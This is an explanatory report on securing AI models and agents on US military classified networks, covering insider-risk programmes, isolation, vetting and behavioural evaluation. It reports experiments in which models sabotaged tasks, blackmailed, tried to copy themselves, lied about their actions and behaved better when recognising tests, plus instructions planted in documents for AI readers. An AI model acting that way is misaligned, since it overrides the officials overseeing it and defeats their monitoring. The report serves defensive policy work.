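How much these systems can do on their own is less clear. Stanley said in the summer that GenAI.mil supported more than 100,000 custom agents. But *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites one official who said users could not build agents on it, connect other software to it or give it access to their inbox. "Agent" may mean different things in these accounts. A chatbot with saved instructions and reference documents can do harm only through what it writes, while an agent that can send messages or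 change files needs all five standard controls.

In May 2026, the department announced agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, NVIDIA, SpaceX and Reflection for AI on classified networks. According to *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026), the agreements cover advanced AI at Levels 6 and 7 to help staff understand situations, combine data and make decisions.

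Anthropic is missing from the list because of a contract dispute. It wanted to bar certain uses of its models connected with mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department insisted on being able to use the models for "all lawful purposes" and later designated the company a supply chain risk, a designation Anthropic is contesting in court. Under Secretary Emil Michael said on 10 September that about 90 percent of the work on classified systems had moved to other models. The dispute was about what people may do with a model, and a contract on either side's terms would not settle what the model might do against its user's wishes.

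### What isolation from the internet limits

Classified networks are cut off from the public internet, which rules out much of what happened in the summer of 2026. An agent on such a network cannot simply break into an outside company, pressure a software maintainer or send documents to a newspaper. It would also have no connection for copying its own weights to a server abroad.

The protection from isolation depends on how secure the remaining links are. A classified network still needs software updates, new models and fresh data, and any route that brings them in could become a way out, as OpenAI's package service did. Isolation also reduces planted instructions without eliminating them. Fewer people can reach the model directly, but analysts bring in foreign documents to study, and an adversary may have written instructions for an AI model into them.

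Boundary controls such as firewalls don't stop harm that occurs entirely inside the network. Suppose an analyst asks a model which of ten warehouses is most likely to hold missiles, and the model confuses two towns with similar names. The commander who will rely on the wrong answer works on the same network, so the answer doesn't have to cross the boundary. An agent with permission to merge duplicate records could also combine two people's files, and a firewall wouldn't stop it.

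Secrets can also leak within a classified network. People with clearances are allowed to see only what their own work requires, but an agent that reads files from two programmes may reveal one programme's secrets to staff on the other. This is another example of the confused deputy problem, and preventing it requires permission checks inside the network.

Isolation may also prevent the developer from seeing how its model behaves. When a company uses ChatGPT over the internet, the model runs on computers that OpenAI controls, so OpenAI can monitor the traffic or search its records later, as it did when it found the Medicare access. When a model runs on an isolated network, the developer sees records only if the government sends them out or lets cleared company staff read them inside. The government has good reason to restrict this, because the records would contain the secrets the network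 protects. But if the developer cannot see the records, someone in government has to store the transcripts, read them and recognise a misbehaving model, probably with less experience of that model than the developer has.

### Apollo's case for treating models as insiders

In June 2026 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive and other unwanted behaviour, proposed that the government extend its insider-risk programmes to AI. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) starts from the official definition of insider risk, which covers the use of authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security. The definition doesn't require malice, so the government can apply it to a model without first deciding whether the model has intentions.

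Models on military networks now have authorised access. In experiments, models have sabotaged tasks, resorted to blackmail, tried to copy themselves and lied about what they had done. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that the insider risk models pose is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk people pose. Most of the government's rules define an insider as a person, so its insider-risk programmes may not cover models.

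They recommend that agencies try to provoke misconduct in tests that resemble the model's actual job, then monitor the model continuously in use and block harmful actions. They also recommend that agencies keep adding controls that prevent harm even if a model gets past the tests and the monitoring, and that the government decide in advance which behaviours would disqualify a model from access.

"Functionally indistinguishable" is too strong. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that a model that misbehaves in contrived experiments won't necessarily do the same in use, and such experiments can't show how often it would. Apollo also works on this sort of testing, so it has an interest in the recommendation. But the central point doesn't depend on the experiments, because OpenAI's agents and Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against real organisations during tests.

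One human case in the paper is Terry Childs, a network engineer for the city of San Francisco who refused to give others control over parts of the city's network. He had legitimate administrative access, so a permission check could not have distinguished him from a loyal engineer. The comparison is useful because an agent with administrative access poses the same problem.

### Vetting, loyalty and punishment

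Human insider programmes monitor what people do on computers, and they also rely on what an agency knows about people in general and can find out about each applicant.

| Measure for people | What carries over to a model | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting before access | Tests of its conduct in the job it will do | Checks of debts, foreign contacts and past behaviour |
| Repeated vetting | New tests after each update | Signs of a personal crisis |
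| Monitoring on classified networks | Most of it, including a record of every tool request | Colleagues who notice that something is wrong |
| Loyalty | Training that makes obedience more likely | An oath, or ties to a country and to colleagues |
| Punishment | Withdrawal of access | Fear of losing a career or going to prison |

The biggest difference between vetting employees and vetting a model is that one approval covers every copy of the model. An agency that vets 1,000 employees and misses one spy still has 999 loyal employees, some of whom may notice the spy. But if it approves one model and runs 1,000 copies, any flaw that the tests missed is in all of them. They can all go wrong on the same day, and none is well placed to detect the problem. However, an agency can test one model far more thoroughly than it can test a person. It can give the same model thousands of opportunities to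 misbehave, and as long as each run starts afresh, the model won't learn from one test to expect the next.

Loyalty checks are the hardest to apply to a model. An investigator can ask a clerk's neighbours about her, and can assume that she wants to keep her job and stay out of prison. Investigators have no comparable background knowledge about a model, and, as with audit logs, there is no good evidence that the prospect of punishment deters one. These methods sometimes fail even for people. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official, and Ana Montes, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, both had access to highly classified information and passed it to foreign governments.

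Withdrawing access should be easier with a model, because an administrator can cancel the credentials of every copy at once. But an agency may depend on the model for its work. The Pentagon spent months replacing Anthropic's models, and Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. An agency with a tested replacement ready can suspend a misbehaving model the same day, so the department's move to several suppliers probably helps, whatever its motive.

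### The case for existing controls and accountable users

Many officials would say that a model is software and that the government already knows how to secure software. Pillitteri and Vassilev wrote that the controls for AI systems "will largely be similar" to those for other programs. On this view, least privilege works whatever the model tries to do, and calling the model an insider could do harm if staff began to treat it as a colleague who shares the blame. A cleared person asks the question, reads the answer, decides what to do and is accountable for the result. Joseph Larson, OpenAI's head of government sales, similarly described ChatGPT on GenAI.mil as pairing powerful tools with safeguards, "meaningful human judgment" and accountability, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*.

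NIST's latest work on agents, a set of ten principles for agent identity published in October 2026, gives this position some support. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that the principles separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try. If the permissions are right, a bad decision by the agent has little effect. Apollo's third recommendation relies on the same idea, so the two sides agree about much of the engineering.

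The reply is convincing for a chatbot that helps someone draft a transport request, because the user knows the subject, reads the draft and signs it. Giving the chatbot its own insider-risk file would cost money and add almost no protection.

Accountability is a weaker control where the user can't check the answer. An official can judge a summary of 500 intercepted messages only after reading them, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary. Accountability takes effect after the event, and it gives the user a reason to be careful but no means of spotting an error. The engineers at Amazon and Meta were also accountable, and this did not prevent the incidents there.

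Heavy use makes this worse. One official told Vincent that staff may not bring in a product unless they have "run it through AI at least once". If ten analysts consult the same model and it misreads a key report, the official may receive ten papers with the same mistake and take their agreement as confirmation. Although each analyst is accountable for one paper, nobody is accountable for the model's effect on all ten.

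The reply also assumes that each action has a user. An agent that works through the night on a list of tasks takes thousands of steps that no person sees. Its permissions still limit it, but somebody ought to have tested whether it uses them sensibly.

### What an approval supports, and what a behavioural evaluation adds

When an official grants an agent authority to operate, others can reasonably conclude that the agency knew what the agent could reach, that an assessor checked the selected controls and reported any failures, and that a named person accepted the remaining risk. The authorization supports a claim such as "the agent's account cannot open the payroll database", at least until something changes, but not "the agent's summaries are accurate" or "the agent deletes only duplicates", unless the agency added tests for these.

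A behavioural evaluation, which tests what a model does or tends to do in given situations, can supply that evidence. For the warehouse question, the agency could give the model 200 old questions with known answers, using documents like those on the real network. To test whether the agent stays in scope, the agency could give it access to tempting but irrelevant files and count how often it opens them.

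Security approval should require running each test many times. *RFC AI Agent Security*, a Princeton response to NIST's request for information, reports that an agent given the same task under identical conditions often produces different outcomes, and argues that an agent can therefore pose a threat without being misaligned. An agent that handles a task correctly 90 percent of the time has only a 35 percent chance of doing so ten times in a row.

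Rare misconduct takes a great many tests to rule out. If an agent misbehaves in a share p of tasks, the chance of seeing no misconduct in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, an evaluator needs roughly

n = 3 / p

Testing for misconduct that occurs in one task out of 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests. If the Pentagon's 100,000 custom agents each did ten tasks a day, that rate would produce 100 cases of misconduct every day, so even 30,000 clean tests would not show that the problem was small. The estimate also holds only if the tests resemble the real work and the model doesn't behave better when it recognises a test.

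The two kinds of evidence fit together in a simple way:

expected harm = number of tasks × rate of misbehaviour × average harm per case

An evaluation estimates how often a model misbehaves. Permissions, isolation and delays reduce the harm each time it does, and an accreditation is evidence that these controls work. An official who has only the evaluation or only the accreditation has to guess either how much harm a single failure could do or how often the model misbehaves.

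By September 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed ten voluntary national security tests of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI before their release, according to Pillitteri and Vassilev. The center's agreements with developers concern what models can do, and a model that can write an attack may never carry one out. Pistillo and colleagues also cite a report that the Pentagon's data had been used for fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, so the version in use may differ from the one tested.

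An authority to operate could account for this by naming the exact model version and requiring a new behavioural evaluation whenever the version changes. When the Pentagon replaced Claude with ChatGPT and Grok on its classified systems, the network could still block the same connections, but officials could infer very little about the new models' behaviour from what they had learned about Claude's.
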